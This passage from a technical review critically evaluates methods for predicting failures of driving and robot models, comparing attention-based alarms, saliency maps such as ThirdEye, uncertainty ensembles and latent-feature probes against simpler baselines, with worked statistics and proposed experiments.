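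For these heads, the program computes the entropy of the weights, which is 0 if one word has all the weight and 1 if every word has the same weight. It divides the current entropy by the average of the previous ten steps and raises an alarm if this ratio stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. Constant entropy gives a ratio of 1, so the alarm goes off even when attention isn't spreading, although Jeong and colleagues describe it as detecting a sudden spread of attention. The alarm stays off only if attention sharpens enough to bring the ratio down to 0.95 or lower at least once every nine steps.

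The researchers chose the attention heads and settings using training runs, then compared the alarm with two simple rules. The stagnation rule checks whether the robot has stopped moving, and the failed-action rule checks whether a forward command has changed its position.

| Method | Straying runs detected, familiar environments | Normal runs flagged | Straying runs detected, new environments | Normal runs flagged |
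|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attention heads | 44.6% | 11.7% | 41.9% | 9.6% |
| Stagnation rule | 24.5% | 4.8% | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| Failed-action rule | 0.3% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 6.3% |

The alarm based on attention heads detected more straying runs than either rule, but it also flagged more normal runs. Both rules are weak baselines because a lost robot usually keeps moving. Jeong and colleagues did not compare the alarm with the model's uncertainty or with a trained detector.

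The alarm's scores for individual steps look better than they are. In the training runs that began normally and then went wrong, its F1 score was 74.1 per cent. These runs contained 2,277 normal and 4,271 straying steps, so flagging every step would have scored 79 per cent.

Straying was also very common, occurring in 44 per cent of the runs in new environments, so about 77 per cent of the flagged runs did involve straying. If only 1 per cent of runs had involved straying, the share among flagged runs would have been about 4 per cent.

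The alarm would be too slow for a car. On the team's physical robot, a small wheeled vehicle, the model makes about 0.3 decisions per second, so nine steps take 30 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. Driving models make decisions much faster, but nobody has tested how many steps their alarms would need. The main paper illustrates a recovery on the wheeled robot but gives no detection rates for it.

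### Comparing a robot arm with its successful runs

In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) used attention to stop a simulated robot arm before it failed at kitchen tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. All four vision-language-action models they tested completed all ten tasks with the original instructions. When the team reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the success rate fell to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the model.

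OGAM combines attention weights with gradients, so that regions count more if they influence the predicted movement. Research on text classifiers gives this approach some support. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that attention combined with its gradient ranked the importance of words better than attention alone.

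The monitor works as follows:

1. It adds up the gradient-weighted attention inside the outline of each object. The outlines come from the simulator.
2. It reduces these sums to four numbers: the attention on the objects named in the instruction, on the strongest other object, on all remaining objects and on the robot's gripper.
3. It compares the sequence of these numbers with a successful run of the same task. A technique called dynamic time warping can match one moment in one run to several moments in the other, so a run is not penalised just for being slow.
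4. It computes how far the run has departed from the successful one and how much of the successful sequence is still missing. If either score stays above its limit for three seconds, the robot stops.

The limits come from successful runs only, with a target of 5 per cent false stops. The table gives the results, together with the number of failures caught when the same method compared the robot's movements instead of its attention (calculated from the published percentages):

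| Model | Failures stopped using attention | Failures stopped using movements | False stops using attention | Median stopping time using attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 48 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

Attention weights detected 106 of the 118 failures, and movements detected 96. The whole difference comes from OpenVLA, since the two methods detected the same number of failures on the other three models combined. Those three models had few failures, and even if a method detects all 11 failures in a sample, its true detection rate could be as low as about 72 per cent.

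The method of comparison matters as much as the use of attention. A simpler monitor that looked only at the attention on the named objects caught 40 to 82 per cent of failures, depending on the model. The model's own uncertainty, which the team could measure for three of the models, caught 15 to 91 per cent. A detector trained on latent features and labelled failures caught 73 to 100 per cent. (Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, describe a newer detector of this type for robot arms.)

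The comparison omits an obvious baseline, a timer that stops the robot once it has taken longer than 95 per cent of successful runs. Successful runs ended when the robot completed the task, while every failed run lasted the full 20 seconds. The timer would therefore have caught every failure with about 5 per cent false stops, provided that its limit was below 20 seconds. OGAM is only useful if it stops the robot earlier than such a timer.

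Most of the failures that OGAM missed had normal attention. The arm reached for the correct object but failed to grasp it.

Darwish and colleagues also gave the models 87 new instructions, and no model carried out any of them. OGAM rejected all of OpenVLA's runs, but a monitor that rejected everything would have done the same. The researchers have not tested OGAM on a physical robot.

### From robots to road vehicles

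As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of how well attention weights predict the failures of a camera-based driving model. The closest result on driving comes from *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026), which uses saliency maps instead of attention weights. It measures how much each of three planners relied on particular image regions and cameras on nuScenes. These measures correlated with the error of the planned path and helped predict collision risk. Computing the maps takes many runs of the planner, which is too slow for use in a moving car.

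*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a monitor for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model that drives cars. The monitor checks whether the model's planned path matches the manoeuvre it described in words, and doesn't use attention. Among 100 cases with a reliable description, 27 per cent of the paths that did not match were unsafe, compared with 3 per cent of those that did. An alarm based on attention weights would have to improve on this check for such a model.

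Engineers could apply Jeong and colleagues' way of choosing heads to a driving model with little change. They would need recorded failures to find the heads whose weights change most, and a separate set of drives to test those heads. Comparing the weights with those from the previous few seconds could also reduce false alarms from slow changes such as dusk.

OGAM would be harder to adapt to driving. An instruction to put the bowl on the plate names the relevant objects, but a command to turn left does not mention the cyclist in the next lane. Someone would have to decide which objects matter in each situation, and a list of expected objects is least reliable in unusual scenes. Using successful runs would also be difficult, because the kitchen objects always started in the same places, whereas traffic at a junction is different every time. Two safe left turns could therefore have quite different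 attention sequences.

False alarms are also more of a problem for a car than for a robot arm, which can usually stop without harm. A car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause an accident. If a monitor raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of 20-second stretches of driving, the driver would get one about every seven minutes.

A first test on driving could use the three driving models and labelled simulation failures from Liang and colleagues, who trained their predictor on latent features. Researchers could save the attention weights from the same drives and compare those in the seconds before each failure with those from safe driving by the same model. They would also need to test whether adding the weights improves a predictor that already uses speed, steering and the planned path, since the robot arm's movements alone were enough to catch most of its failures.

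## Whether saliency maps add anything to images, uncertainty and outputs

Any car that could compute a saliency map already has the camera image used to make it, the steering command or planned path, and measurements such as speed. A map is worth computing only if it improves a failure predictor that already uses this information. Whether it does can be partly worked out from how the maps are computed, without an experiment.

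### What the image already contains

Let X be the camera image, M its saliency map, and Y a variable that is 1 if a failure follows and 0 if not. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y on average. If the driving model stays the same, the map is a function of the image, M = g(X), and it follows that

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

I(Y; M | X) = 0

The first line, a case of the data processing inequality, means that the map holds no more information about the failure than the image does. The second line means that the map adds nothing for a predictor that already makes full use of the image. Such a predictor could in principle contain a copy of the driving model and compute the map itself.

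The argument requires that the driving model's weights stay fixed across all the frames and that the predictor receive every input used to compute the map. If the map is computed from a high-resolution image and the predictor receives a lower-resolution copy, the map can show a faint lane marking that is missing from the copy. A score based on two consecutive maps must be compared with a predictor that receives both images, and if the driving model also uses speed or a route command, the predictor needs those too. The predictor must also be able to learn whatever connection exists between the image and the failure.

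With real networks and a few hundred recorded failures, that last condition usually fails, so maps could help. Suppose a driving model leaves the road whenever it follows a tar seam instead of the lane marking. To predict these failures from images, a network has to learn what seams look like and which ones the driving model follows. If a map shows the seam as a bright line, as it may, the network has much less to learn. This may explain the result of the 2019 comparison of maps with raw images.

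The argument also applies to SmoothGrad, which adds random noise, so its map is not a function of the image alone. The noise comes from a random number generator that has no connection with the failure, so both lines still hold, and the noise can only blur the information in the map. The exception is noise that also affects the driving. If a model steered with some of its units randomly switched off, a map computed with the same units off could contain information about that particular steering command that the image lacks.

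The steering command is also a function of the image, but it carries much less detail than the saliency map. On a straight road, a model may output 0° both when it follows the lane markings and when it follows a seam that is about to curve away, yet the maps may differ. So a map from a fixed model can add information to the model's output, although it cannot add any to the image.

### When the driving model changes

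However, if the frames come from several driving models, some of them faulty, the map depends on both the image X and the model F that is driving. Then M = g(X, F), so I(Y; M | X) can be greater than zero.

Suppose a sound model and a mutant each drive up to the same bend equally often. The mutant always leaves the road and the sound model never does. If both reach the bend in the same position, their images are the same, so the images hold no information about the failure and a predictor that uses only the images has an AUROC of 0.5. If the two models' saliency maps differ, the map holds the full 1 bit of information about the failure, and a predictor that uses it can reach an AUROC of 1.

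A label identifying the driving model would work as well as the map here. In practice a car usually runs one model, and its engineers know which one it is but not whether it has a fault. If they have recorded its failures, they can train a predictor on the images from those drives to learn where the model goes wrong. Maps have a clearer advantage when a model is new and nobody has recorded its failures.

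The example assumes, however, that the mutant reaches the bend in the same position as the sound model. A car's steering affects what its camera records next, so a mutant that drifts or weaves produces images from odd positions in the lane. A fault in the model can therefore show up in the images too, though later than in the maps. The length of this delay has to be measured, and it matters for the results below.

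### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Uncertainty estimates are the main alternative to saliency maps for looking inside a driving model. Grewal and colleagues tested two kinds.

Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them. Programs normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on while the car drives. The program runs the same image through the network T times, each time with different units switched off, and obtains T steering values s₁, …, s_T. Their average serves as the steering command and their variance as the uncertainty:

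mean = (1/T) · Σ sₖ

uncertainty = (1/T) · Σ (sₖ − mean)²

A deep ensemble uses the same two formulas, but the steering values come from separately trained networks. The networks have the same design and training images, but differ in their random starting weights and in the order of those images during training. Training pushes every network towards the same answers on the training images, but their answers may differ on other kinds of images.

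The values below are made up, for an ensemble of five:

| Image | Steering values | Mean | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar road | 4.9°, 5.1°, 5.0°, 4.8°, 5.2° | 5.0° | 0.02 |
| Same road in fog | 1°, 9°, 4°, −2°, 8° | 4.0° | 17.2 |

The average command hardly changes in the fog, but the uncertainty rises by a factor of 860. The method fails when the networks are all wrong in the same way. If all five have learned from wrong training labels to go straight on at a certain bend, they all output 0° and the uncertainty is 0.

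To use Monte Carlo dropout, Grewal and colleagues had to add a dropout layer between each pair of layers in the driving model and retrain it. They tried dropout rates from 5 to 35 per cent and between 2 and 128 runs per image. Networks with a rate above 40 per cent could not complete a lap. The lowest rate worked best, and more than 32 runs brought no improvement. For the ensembles, they trained 138 networks and combined them into 30 groups of 2 to 120.

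### The 2024 retest

Grewal and colleagues reused the drives that Stocco and colleagues had recorded for ThirdEye in extreme and moderate weather and with mutants. Stocco and Tonella worked on both studies. Grewal and colleagues counted 265 failures, compared with 349 in the 2022 study, and changed the scoring in two ways.

The 2022 study treated 15 frames as one second in every recording, but the three groups of drives came from different machines with different frame rates. The SelfOracle study, which supplied the drives in extreme weather, counted 30 frames as about three seconds. At that rate, 15 frames last about 1.5 seconds, and the window labelled three seconds reached back about 4.5 seconds. Grewal and colleagues calculated the real frame rate of each drive.

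They also tried five alarm limits for each method, designed to produce false alarms in 0.001 to 5 per cent of normal windows, and reported the best for each. The best limit was 5 per cent for ThirdEye, 1 per cent for SelfOracle and Monte Carlo dropout, and 0.1 per cent for the ensembles. In 2022 the limit had been 5 per cent for both ThirdEye and SelfOracle.

The table gives F3 scores in per cent, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. ThirdEye uses its frame-change score in both years.

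| Tests | ThirdEye, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2024 | SelfOracle, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2024 | Dropout, 32 runs | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 80 | 66 | 33 | 92 | 71 | 87 | 100 |
| Moderate weather | 80 | 47 | 69 | 76 | 67 | 89 | 90 |
| Mutants | 96 | 84 | 69 | 57 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| Average of the three | 85 | 66 | 57 | 75 | 76 | 90 | 94 |

ThirdEye went from well ahead of SelfOracle to nine points behind it, and the ensembles beat both. SelfOracle's 2022 score of 33 was probably a copying error and should have been about 68, which would make the swing smaller than it looks. With that correction, SelfOracle rose by only about six points overall, while ThirdEye fell by 19.

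Grewal and colleagues attribute the changes in both tools' results to the new windows. For SelfOracle, the stricter limit probably also contributed. ThirdEye's limit was the same in both years, so the windows are the more likely cause, but the paper is inconsistent about which drives they applied to. The description of the experiment mentions all three groups of drives, but the discussion mentions only extreme weather, and ThirdEye's largest fall was in moderate weather.

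In extreme weather the two older tools caught almost the same share of failures, 94 per cent for ThirdEye and 95 per cent for SelfOracle, but ThirdEye's precision was only 19 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for SelfOracle. For every 100 failures, these averages imply about 400 false alarms from ThirdEye and 37 from SelfOracle. In moderate weather ThirdEye had 75 per cent recall and 12 per cent precision, compared with 84 and 44 per cent for SelfOracle. A stricter limit would have reduced ThirdEye's false alarms, but it would have missed so many more failures that its F3 score would have fallen. Its best limit was the most permissive of the five, so an even more permissive one might have scored higher.

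The gap between SelfOracle and ThirdEye also depends on the lead time. One second before the failure, SelfOracle's average F3 was 89 and ThirdEye's was 69. Three seconds before, the scores were 61 and 62, so most of SelfOracle's advantage comes from warnings that leave little time to react.

The retest has a serious gap as a comparison of maps with images because it includes only one of ThirdEye's three scores, the one based on how much the map changes from frame to frame. It omits the reconstruction score, the closest counterpart to SelfOracle, so we cannot tell whether the maps were less informative than the images or the frame-change score made poor use of them.

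The ensembles' near-perfect results also need some caution. In extreme weather, the 50-network ensemble had a precision of 100 per cent, but ensembles of five or ten networks had 42 per cent. The paper mentions only one normal lap for each group of drives, so the team may have used the same lap to set the alarm limit and to count false alarms. If a lap has 200 one-second windows and none of them triggers an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, or roughly one false alarm a minute. The team also picked the best limits and ensembles by their scores on the test failures, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic for all methods, because an engineer without recorded failures could not choose this way.

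### Sound networks scoring the mutants' drives

ThirdEye did much better than SelfOracle on the mutants, as we would expect from the information argument. More surprisingly, the ensembles did even better. This seems to be because of which networks computed the uncertainty.

The ensembles consisted of newly trained networks, and Grewal and colleagues kept only those that could drive several laps without a mistake. The mutants' drives were existing recordings. The team computed more than 15 million uncertainty scores for about 380,000 recorded images, or about 41 per image. The scores were therefore apparently calculated by running sound networks on images that a mutant's camera had recorded, without using the mutant itself. ThirdEye's maps, by contrast, came from the mutants.

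If so, the ensemble did not measure the uncertainty of the model that was driving. In the made-up case below, a mutant goes straight on at a bend where the five sound networks agree that the car should turn:

| | Steering |
|---|---|
| Mutant | 0° |
| Sound networks | 10.1°, 9.8°, 10.2°, 9.9°, 10.0° |
| Uncertainty of the sound networks | 0.02 |

The uncertainty is as low as on the familiar road above, even though the car is about to leave the road. It rises only if the mutant has driven the car to a position where the unmutated networks disagree. Grewal and colleagues take dropout's good results on mutants as evidence that it captures uncertainty inside the model. But the network with dropout was apparently unmutated too, so its results are not evidence of this.

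A sound ensemble, like SelfOracle, computes its score from the images alone, so it has no more information about the mutant than SelfOracle does. Yet an ensemble of ten caught 95 per cent of the mutants' failures, as many as ThirdEye, with a precision of 100 per cent compared with ThirdEye's 43. The images must have contained signs of trouble that SelfOracle's autoencoder missed. In these tests, then, most of the mutants' failures could be detected without saliency maps from the faulty model.

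The images seem to contain less the further ahead one looks, as they should if the signs come from the car's position. The table shows the percentage of mutants' failures that each method caught:

| Time before the failure | ThirdEye | Ensemble of 10 | Ensemble of 5 | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 99 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| 2 seconds | 97 | 97 | 96 | 49 |
| 3 seconds | 91 | 87 | 81 | 41 |

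At three seconds, ThirdEye caught slightly more failures than the ensembles. The maps may have shown the fault before the car drifted, or ThirdEye may have been raising alarms throughout the mutants' laps, which the 2022 study did not rule out. The same could be true of the ensembles, because their alarm limit also came from a fault-free model's lap, and a mutant that always drives a little oddly might trigger them constantly.

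The comparison is rather artificial for a developer, because someone with five sound networks would let one of them drive. If there were a reason to run the suspect model anyway, such as checking a new version against an old one, subtracting its steering angle from the sound networks' average would immediately reveal the 10° error. If the fault lay in the training data, a new ensemble trained on the same data would share it. A test of the case that matters in development would need each ensemble to contain several copies of the same mutant, trained from different starting weights. The copies might disagree widely and give a clear warning if the fault were a bad learning rate, but they might agree on the wrong answer if the labels were wrong.

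The retest also did not examine whether maps and uncertainty work better together. Grewal and colleagues considered combining Monte Carlo dropout with ThirdEye but did not expect it to beat the ensembles, because it would need more computing power. The extra computing power is a reason not to use the combination, but it doesn't indicate how many failures the combination would catch.

The published figures limit how much ThirdEye could add to the ensemble of ten. Three seconds before the mutants' failures, the ensemble missed 13 per cent of them and ThirdEye missed 9 per cent. Adding ThirdEye would therefore raise the ensemble's recall by at least 4 points, and by 13 if it caught every failure that the ensemble missed. It would also add false alarms, and a program that warned at random often enough would catch a few of those missed failures too.

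### Latent features against a planner's outputs

Researchers have studied the same problem more thoroughly for latent features, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Like saliency maps, latent features come from inside the driving model, and they may give a predictor only information that simpler signals already provide.

Advani and colleagues tested this on the planner VAD with recorded drives from nuScenes. One predictor received 512 latent features from the part of VAD that plans the path. Another received 24 ordinary numbers: nine that describe the car's motion, three for the driving command and twelve for the positions of the six planned waypoints. A third received all 536. The three predictors were small networks of the same type, trained on the same frames. The table gives their AUROC for different definitions of failure:

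| Failure | Latent features | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human's path above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision that the human avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to the side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction wrong by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

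The 24 ordinary numbers did better than the latent features in every row, and adding the latent features never produced a gain that Advani and colleagues could distinguish from chance. By the second definition in the table, 31.4 per cent of all VAD's plans were failures. If a predictor rejected the fifth of plans it rated riskiest, the failure rate among the rest would be 20.0 per cent with the latent features, 17.1 per cent with the ordinary numbers and 17.6 per cent with both.

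These results are partly unsurprising, because the planned path is part of the definition of failure in the first four rows, which gives an advantage to any predictor that is given the path. The team therefore included failures that depend on things the 24 numbers do not describe. The ordinary numbers still predicted better when failure depended on the position of the road boundary. When it depended on whether the planned path comes within one metre of another road user, the latent features reached 0.705 and the ordinary numbers 0.703.

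The choice of baseline determined the result. For the second definition in the table, the latent features reached 0.844, higher than motion and command alone (0.753) or path and command alone (0.815). A researcher who had used only one of these baselines would have concluded that looking inside the model was worthwhile.

The latent features probably contain at least as much information about the planned path, since VAD computes the path from them. But 24 numbers that give the path and speed directly are easier to learn from than 512 that encode them in an unknown way. Supporters of saliency maps hope for the reverse, that the processed signal will be easier to learn from.

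Advani and colleagues also tried novelty scores, which were nearly useless for predicting VAD's failures on nuScenes. The AUROC was 0.500 on its camera features and 0.526 on its bird's-eye-view features, where 0.5 is chance. VAD's planning features did contain plenty of information about failures, which trained predictors could use. ThirdEye and SelfOracle also rely on novelty, but they were tested on failures caused by fog, snow, darkness and deliberate faults. The nuScenes result suggests that novelty may be of little use for errors a planner makes in familiar conditions, though nobody has tried it there with saliency maps.

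A second system, LaneSegNet, gave similar results. It draws a map of the lanes from camera images, and a frame counted as a failure if the drawn lanes were on average more than half a metre from the true ones. Latent features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.780, and the drawn lanes alone with 0.825. Adding the features to the lanes changed the AUROC by −0.014, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.035 to 0.008. Another way of combining them changed it by 0.007, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.015. These intervals rule out a large gain but not a small one, and a different type of network might extract more from the features.

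### A latent probe in closed-loop driving

Liang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their probe, a small predictor that uses latent features, did better than three methods that use the driving model's plans and predictions. The strongest of the three was temporal consistency, a score that rises when the planned path and controls change a lot from moment to moment. The other two estimate how much worse the plan would be if other road users behaved differently from what the model predicts.

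| Driving model | AUROC, latent probe | AUROC, temporal consistency | Failures caught, latent probe | Failures caught, temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 50% | 51% |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 73% | 57% |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 71% | 72% |

The percentages apply when each method raises false alarms in at most 5 per cent of safe frames. The probe ranked frames better than temporal consistency for all three driving models, but for two of them it caught no more failures. It warned slightly earlier. For DriveTransformer, the average warning came 0.70 seconds before the failure instead of 0.63, with missed failures counted as zero.

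The two studies differ most in their baselines. Advani and colleagues used a network trained on examples of failure, with the car's motion and planned path as inputs. Liang and colleagues compared their trained probe with fixed-formula scores, so the probe had both access to the latent features and training on recorded failures, and the experiment cannot separate the two advantages. When Advani and colleagues gave the baseline and the latent-feature predictor the same training, the advantage of latent features disappeared. Both studies include VAD, and in Liang and colleagues' study an untrained score based on VAD's outputs came within 0.043 of the probe. A predictor trained on the same outputs might well close that gap, but nobody has checked.

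The data differ too. In nuScenes, the car follows a recorded human drive, whatever VAD plans. The car's own motion is unusually informative in this dataset, and Advani and colleagues cite earlier work in which a planner given only that motion did nearly as well as planners with cameras. A predictor that uses motion may also benefit from how informative it is in nuScenes.

In the simulations of Liang and colleagues, the driving models controlled the car, so their mistakes affected what happened next. Their failures included running red lights. The car's speed and planned path may not indicate that a light is red, because a plan to cross the junction at 40 km/h is safe when the light is green. Latent features could contain the light's colour, so they might add information about these failures that speed and path lack.

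Further results from the DriveTransformer tests are mixed on whether a probe would add anything to a baseline of the car's motion and planned path. A probe limited to the features that describe the car's own plan caught 50 per cent of failures, as many as the full probe, but much of the information in those features is probably available from the planned path. A probe limited to the features for other road users had a higher AUROC than the plan-only probe (0.812 compared with 0.795), and the baseline would contain no direct information about other road users.

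The two studies are compatible. Latent features predict failures well, but for closed-loop driving it is not yet known whether they improve on a trained predictor that uses the outputs. Liang and colleagues could test this by training one more baseline on their existing recordings.

A simple baseline can be strong if it uses the right quantities. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) describes Foresee, a tool that searches simulated drives for near misses and then alters them slightly to provoke a collision. It chooses the moments to alter using speed, rate of turn, position and distance to other road users. It exposed 38 per cent more failures than the same procedure did when SelfOracle chose the moments from camera images. Foresee gets the exact position of every road user from the simulator and is used to find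 test cases, so the result does not apply directly to warnings in a moving car.

### The missing test for saliency maps

A predictor's score alone does not show how much it would add to another predictor. Suppose a predictor using the driving model's outputs catches 80 of 100 failures, and one using saliency maps catches 70 at the same false alarm rate. If all 70 are among the 80, the maps add nothing. If the 70 include the 20 that the first predictor missed, the two together catch every failure. ThirdEye's comparisons with SelfOracle and the ensembles report only each method's total.

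As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of how much saliency maps add to a trained predictor that uses motion, outputs and images. The procedure of Advani and colleagues would need few changes:

1. Let one driving model, with fixed weights, drive many routes in a simulator. Record its failures, images, maps, speed and planned paths, and keep separate routes for training and testing.
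2. Train a predictor on speed, steering and planned path over the last few seconds. Train a second one that also receives the images, and a third that also receives the uncertainty of an ensemble.
3. Add the saliency maps to each of the three, leaving the frames and the training procedure unchanged.
4. Repeat this with substitutes for the maps, such as the output of an ordinary edge filter or maps from a different driving model.
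5. Set every alarm limit to the same false alarm rate in safe driving, and compare which failures each predictor catches. Calculate the uncertainty of the difference by resampling whole routes.

With a fixed driving model, any gain over images can only come from easier learning, so the maps should be compared with substitutes. An edge filter that picks out lane markings may make learning just as easy, and the maps would be worth computing only if they beat it. If maps from another model worked equally well, the gain would not depend on what this model was doing. If the maps improved predictions from outputs alone, but not once the predictor also received images, an engineer could use the images and skip computing the maps.

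Faulty models need a separate experiment, in which the mutants used for testing have faults that were absent from the predictor's training data. The baseline should include the difference between the mutant's steering and that of a trusted older model, because a developer who has such a model can compute this difference with one extra run.

Such experiments need many failures. Suppose that, in every 100 failures, adding maps lets a predictor catch 10 it used to miss but makes it miss 5 it used to catch, so recall rises from 70 to 75 per cent. Researchers would need about 470 independent failures to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 2024 retest had 265 across three kinds of test, and often several came from the same lap and so were not independent.

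## Failures that saliency maps are likely to miss

A warning system that uses saliency maps depends on four premises:

1. The map reflects what the driving model's output depends on.
2. What the output depends on changes before a failure.
3. This change differs from the changes that occur in safe driving.
4. It appears early enough for someone to act.

If one of these four premises is false for some type of failure, the system either misses the failure or warns of it amid many false alarms. Even the predictor that Mohseni and colleagues trained on recorded errors missed many errors, and they did not sort the misses by cause. Timing depends partly on the car's speed and computer, but the other three premises can be examined without a moving car.

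### Maps that barely depend on the network

If a saliency map reflects what a network's output depends on, replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights layer by layer, from the output back to the first layer, and recomputed the map at each stage. In another test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels. It matched those labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images but could only guess on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

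| Method | How it scores a pixel | Map after the weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | Changes |
| SmoothGrad | Average slope over noisy copies | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients | Changes |
| Gradient × input | Slope times brightness | Keeps the object's outline, but the signs change |
| Guided Backprop | Slope, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back | Hardly changes |
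| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop times Grad-CAM | Hardly changes |

Predicting failures involves both debugging a model and finding outliers in data, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods which fail these tests are unsuitable for either task.

SmoothGrad, the method ThirdEye uses, passed the test. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that as the weights became random, SmoothGrad's map turned into a rough drawing of the image's edges instead of noise. The book treats passing the test as a bare minimum for any method.

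Adebayo and colleagues explain the edges with a tiny network that has one convolutional filter, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. Take a row of seven pixels that crosses a lane marking, with brightness 0.2 for the road and 0.9 for the paint:

0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2

The random weights might give a filter that computes 0.3 × left pixel − 0.5 × right pixel. The result is −0.04 on plain road, −0.18 in the middle of the paint, and −0.39 at the left edge of the paint. The network sets these negative results to zero. Only the right edge gives a positive result, 0.27 − 0.10 = 0.17. The gradient map therefore scores the two pixels at that edge 0.3 and 0.5 and all the others 0, so it picks out the lane marking even though the network has never been trained.

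Adebayo and colleagues did not test VisualBackProp, the method behind the 2019 failure predictor. Mohseni and colleagues cite the tests but don't report running any on their own maps. VisualBackProp ignores the fully connected layers, so randomising them would certainly leave the map of any image unchanged, even though the steering would become meaningless.

The result is harder to predict when the convolutional layers are also random. VisualBackProp maps look similar to those of layer-wise relevance propagation, and *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that layer-wise relevance propagation still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of a network had random weights. However, VisualBackProp passed a version of the shuffled-label test. When Chen and colleagues trained a steering network on random angles, its VisualBackProp map no longer picked out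 the edge of the road. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls VisualBackProp a heuristic and found no notable use of gradient maps in end-to-end driving until then.

Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, tried to repair the method for a self-driving wheelchair. Their version also works back through the fully connected layers, following only the largest tenth of the weights in each. It treats those weights as equal, so it shows which connections are strong but not how strong.

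Later work has mostly confirmed the division between gradient methods and methods that alter the gradient during backpropagation. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) attributes the problem to the altered rules, which make the map depend less and less on the output it is meant to explain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that left gradients unaltered was sensitive to random weights, though the results also depended on how the random weights were chosen. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), maps from altered gradients show which image information the network used and should not be read as importance scores.

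Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the test itself. If an image contains a single handwritten digit on a plain background, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, so their similarity is weak evidence about the method. Yona and Greenfeld made images with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a certain group. On these images, even Guided Backprop gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's map highlighted the correct object.

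A road image is more like the single digit, since lane markings are often its strongest edges. Nobody appears to have run a fairer test for driving, which would be to put two roads side by side, train a network to steer by the left one, and check whether the saliency map leaves out the road on the right.

The main evidence for the maps is still the experiment in which Bojarski and colleagues shifted the highlighted regions and PilotNet's steering shifted with them. It shows that VisualBackProp can find the regions that influence steering when a trained network is driving normally. A warning system also needs the map to identify those regions correctly when the network is making a mistake.

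How much it matters whether a saliency map depends on the driving model's weights varies with the cause of the failure. In thick fog, even an edge detector loses the lane markings, so a program that monitored the detector's output could raise an alarm without any information about the driving model. But a map can reveal a fault inside the model only if it depends on the weights.

### Small image changes that rearrange the map

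Saliency maps can also change when the network's output does not. Adebayo and colleagues cite two 2017 studies, by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues, in which researchers manipulated the maps on purpose. In a typical attack, someone alters an image slightly so that the map highlights something else while the network gives the same answer as before.

The four-pixel network used earlier to explain gradients shows how this is possible. The small brightness change that switches on its edge filter triples one pixel's score but moves the steering by only 0.2°. An attacker searches for a pattern of tiny changes that switches many such filters on or off at once.

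An attacker could manipulate a saliency map so that a failure predictor raises a false alarm while the car drives well, or so that the map looks normal while the car drives badly. *When Explanations Lie* mentions a related result by Viering and colleagues, who slightly changed a network's architecture and could then make its Grad-CAM maps show whatever they liked.

These studies don't show how often such changes happen by accident, such as from sensor noise or image compression. Random disturbances are much less efficient at causing them than a deliberate search, and SmoothGrad averages out many of the sudden jumps. Researchers have not yet tried the attacks on a saliency-based failure predictor.

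### A model whose map never changes

A saliency map can't help predict failures if it looks the same in safe and unsafe driving, even if it is perfectly faithful to the model. The extreme case is a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, whose gradient map is the weights w for every frame. Adebayo and colleagues show that SmoothGrad also gives w, because it averages identical gradient maps. Any score computed from such a map is the same for every frame, so its AUROC is 0.5, even if the model's steering error ranges from 0° to 40°.

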